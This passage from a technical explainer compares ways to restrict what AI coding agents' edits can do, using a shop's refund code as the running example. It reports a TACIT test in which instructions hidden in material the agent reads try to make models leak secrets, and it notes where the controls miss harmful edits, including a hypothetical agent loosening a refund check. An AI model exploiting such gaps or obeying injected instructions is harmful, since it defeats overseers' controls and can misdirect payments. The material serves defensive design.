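The shop could instead handle refunds in a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so the `getcontext` edit would change the rounding mode only in the invoice process. An endless loop in the invoice code would also no longer block refunds.

The refund process still depends on any data it gets from the invoice process. If the invoice process returns the wrong amount for a customer's payment, the refund will be wrong. The two processes may also run code from the same source file. If both load `money.py`, switching it to half-up rounding changes how both processes round the next time the shop installs its program.

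A process is also a coarse unit for granting access. If one package needs the network, the operating system has to allow network access for the whole process. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) sets finer limits for programs in Go, whose compiler combines a program and all its packages into one executable. The tool uses the chain of function calls behind each request to the operating system to identify which package made it, and allows only the kinds of operation that the package used in earlier runs. When the researchers planted malicious code in packages of real Go projects, the tool identified it in 98% of cases, compared with 32% for limits on the whole process.

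### Code that can use only what it receives

A capability-safe language sets boundaries inside a process. A capability is a value that gives access to a resource, such as an open file or a network connection. In the object-capability model, which *LACUNA* (2026) traces back to 1966, code can perform an effect only if it holds a reference to the matching capability. Code can't forge that reference, so other code has to pass it in. In Python, by contrast, code can look up what it wants by name, as described earlier.

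JavaScript can be restricted in this way with *SES*, a library that adds "Hardened JavaScript" to existing JavaScript engines. Its `lockdown` function freezes the built-in objects that all code shares. The developer can then run code in compartments, each with its own global variables. A new compartment has no access to files, the network or the clock. If the shop were written in JavaScript, it could run its invoice code like this:

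```js
lockdown();
const invoices = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ roundMoney }),
  __options__: true,   // temporary setting
});
invoices.evaluate(invoiceCode);
```

The invoice code can call `roundMoney`, but `harden` stops it from altering that function. The variable that holds the rounding mode is outside the compartment, so the invoice code can't change that either. An agent that edits only `invoiceCode` therefore can't write an equivalent of the `getcontext` edit.

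This protection depends on what the developer passes in. `harden` freezes an object's surface, but the object's functions can still change hidden data. Passing in a function that sets the rounding mode would bring the problem back. Code in a compartment can also run forever or use up memory, which would stop refunds in the same process.

LavaMoat, a set of tools from the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask, uses compartments to protect applications from malicious packages. According to LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, a policy file lists the global variables, built-in modules and other packages that each package may use. An entry can allow a package to call `fs.readFile` without allowing the rest of the file module.

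The policy doesn't restrict the application's own code, which a coding agent usually edits. The shop would have to turn its invoice code into a package to put it under a policy. LavaMoat also generates the policy from whatever the code uses, so regenerating it after an agent's edit permits everything the agent added. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* therefore stresses that the security comes from a person reviewing each change to the policy. A path rule can help by making the policy file read-only for the agent.

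### Types that show what a function can touch

A function's type describes the values it takes and returns. In Haskell, a programming language, the type also shows whether the function can do anything besides compute its result:

```haskell
roundMoney :: Decimal -> Decimal
saveRefund :: Decimal -> IO ()
```

`roundMoney` takes a decimal and returns a decimal, and its type shows that it can't write a file. Any function that writes files, directly or by running another function, has the effect type `IO`. `saveRefund` has that type, so it may write files or use the network. If an agent adds a file write to `roundMoney`, it has to change the function's type, and files that expect the old type no longer compile. Haskell has a few ways around this restriction, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell removes them.

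*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses effect types to restrict what agents do. The agent writes a Haskell program, and the harness runs it only if it has the required type. In one example, the required type is a plain integer, so the harness rejects a program that deletes the server's files before computing a factorial.

`IO` alone allows either everything or nothing, so developers can define narrower effects. Zhou and colleagues define one that permits file access only within authorised folders. Another lets an agent add entries to a bibliography only if they came from a trusted database. These entries have a special type, and only the library that fetches them can create values of it.

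The shop could similarly make its payment function accept only a `RefundAmount`, and let only the refund module create one. Code in other files then couldn't pay out an arbitrary amount. The refund module could still calculate the wrong amount, and so could the rounding function it calls.

Capture checking, an experimental feature of the language Scala 3, gives more detail by naming the capabilities that a function may use:

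```scala
String -> Unit          // uses no capability
String ->{file} Unit    // may use file
```

The compiler works out most of these sets and rejects code that uses a capability missing from its type. The sets may include capabilities the code never uses, so the analysis is safe in the sense used earlier. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends it so that a type can refer to a whole kind of capability instead of naming each one.

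### Capture checking for agents

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harness called TACIT around this feature. The agent submits short Scala programs instead of making ordinary tool calls, and the programs run only if they pass the compiler's checks. When the agent reads a secret file, it gets the contents inside a wrapper. It can process them only with functions that use no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped, so the agent can't print the secret or send it anywhere.

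The team tested TACIT on a sample project with a folder of secrets, using two models that are no longer current. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read, then added 11 direct requests for secrets. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

| Model | Trials | Leaks, secrets wrapped | Leaks, plain text |
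|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 requests for secrets | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden instructions | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 requests for secrets | 0 | 8 |

The zeros with wrapped secrets are expected given the design, because a program that would print a secret doesn't compile. They hold for any model, as long as the compiler and TACIT's own library are correct.

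Writing Scala barely affected the agents' ordinary work. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher writing Scala than making normal tool calls. On 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

TACIT checks the programs a coding agent runs to do its work, but not the code the agent leaves in the repository. An agent with permission to write to `money.py` can submit a Scala program that replaces `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` with `ROUND_HALF_UP`. The compiler accepts the program because writing text to that file is permitted. Used this way, TACIT is a more precise file-level permission, enforced by a type checker. Odersky and colleagues also warn that its guarantee doesn't cover outside commands that the agent starts. Limiting what the shop itself can do would require writing the shop's code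 in a language with these checks and having the harness compile it after every edit.

### Comparing capabilities before and after an edit

Go's types don't record effects, but Google's Capslock (*capslock*, 2025) looks for them by following calls from each package, through its dependencies, to privileged operations in Go's standard library. These operations fall into classes such as `FILES`, `NETWORK` and `EXEC` (running other programs). There is also a Java version and an experimental Rust version.

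Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) covers a companion command that compares two versions of a repository and lists the capabilities that packages have gained. This makes a simple scope check. Let *C*(*P*) be the set of pairs of a package and a capability it can reach, and let *A* be the new pairs that the task allows. The edit passes if

*C*(*P′*) ∖ *C*(*P*) ⊆ *A*,

where the left side contains the pairs found only in the new program.

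Suppose the shop is written in Go and its `money`, `invoice` and `refund` packages start with no capabilities. The task is to change how invoices round, so *A* is empty.

| Edit | New pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice` sends each invoice to an outside server | `invoice` and `NETWORK` | Fails |
| `money` reads the rounding mode from a file | `money`, `invoice` and `refund`, each with `FILES` | Fails |
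| `money` switches to half-up rounding | None | Passes |

Unlike a path rule, the check detects how the second edit affects `refund`. Nobody edited `refund`, but Capslock follows its calls into `money` and reports that refunds now depend on a file.

The classes are broad. `FILES` covers both reading and writing, so a package that already reads files can start deleting them without gaining a new pair. Capslock can also raise false alarms. In an example from Google's *Caveats*, a function opens a file only if one of its inputs is true, but Capslock reports every caller, including those that always pass false. Capslock flags reflection and code it can't analyse, but it doesn't report data races, in which two parts of a program use the same variable at once. In Go, some data races can lead to arbitrary behaviour.

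git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) describes a tool that runs this comparison whenever someone submits a change. It stores the accepted capabilities in a file, and fails with an example of the calls involved if a package gains a new one. The sample settings ignore `FILES` and `NETWORK` because they produce too many reports, but a scope check would need both. The harness also has to make the file of accepted capabilities read-only for the agent.

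A similar experiment with npm packages suggests how often such a check would stop harmless changes. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) tested a rule that allowed each package only the built-in JavaScript features its previous version had used. The rule would have stopped 9 of 10 past attacks, including the one on event-stream, although the program crashed in five of those nine cases. Among the 1,000 packages that others rely on most, 14.7% of patch releases needed a feature the previous version hadn't used, so a developer would have had to approve those small updates by hand.

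### What the stricter designs cost

Adding capture checking to existing code can require fairly few changes. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports on converting Scala's collections library, which provides lists and other containers. About 3% of the lines changed, and 88% of the methods kept their old signatures. The new checks took up 13% of the compile time. The programmers had to override the checker in 30 places, where the guarantee depends on their judgment. Containers do little input or output themselves, so a program full of database calls would probably need more annotations.

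A project in another language must be rewritten or rely on less strict tools. LavaMoat is designed to protect JavaScript applications without a rewrite, and most ordinary JavaScript does run after `lockdown`. Code that fails usually tries to override a property it inherits from a frozen built-in object, and it often needs only a small fix. Python has no comparable option in wide use, so the easiest choice for the shop is probably to move refunds into a separate process.

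Every boundary also hinders some legitimate tasks. If customers ask for invoices by email, the invoice code needs access to a mail service, and someone has to grant it. When access requests are frequent, people may start approving them without checking them, as many users did in the reports of file misuse described earlier.

### When the edit needs nothing new

The designs stop different edits. The table shows what happens with four edits to the shop, assuming that the invoice code receives only the functions it needs:

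| Edit | Separate processes | Compartments | Effect types | Capslock comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice code changes the shared rounding mode | Refunds stay the same | Blocked | Doesn't compile | Not reported |
| Invoice code writes to a new file | Depends on the process's permissions | Blocked | Doesn't compile | Reported |
| `round_money` switches to half-up | Refunds change if they use it | Refunds change | Refunds change | Not reported |
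| Refund code loosens its check on who may claim | Wrong people get refunds | Wrong people get refunds | Wrong people get refunds | Not reported |

None of these methods prevents the last two edits, because they limit which resources code can access, and code can produce a wrong result without accessing any new resource. `roundMoney` has the type `Decimal -> Decimal` whether it rounds half-even or half-up. A more detailed type could require that a refund never exceeds the payment, but somebody would have to write a specification of refunds, as with the proofs discussed earlier.

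The tools' developers acknowledge this limit. Odersky and colleagues say that correct results are not a goal of TACIT. Google cautions that a library with the expected capabilities may still return incorrect results or never return. Cesarano and colleagues say their tool isn't meant to stop logic bugs or weakened input checks, unless someone later exploits them to do something the package doesn't normally do.

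Access decisions are where this matters most. Suppose the shop pays a refund only if this function returns `True`:

```python
def may_refund(user, order):
    return user.id == order.customer_id
```

An agent trying to resolve a complaint about rejected refunds adds `or order.total < 20`. The function still opens no files, contacts no servers and returns either `True` or `False`. But anyone can now claim the refund on someone else's small order, and the payment code, which already has permission to send money, will pay them.
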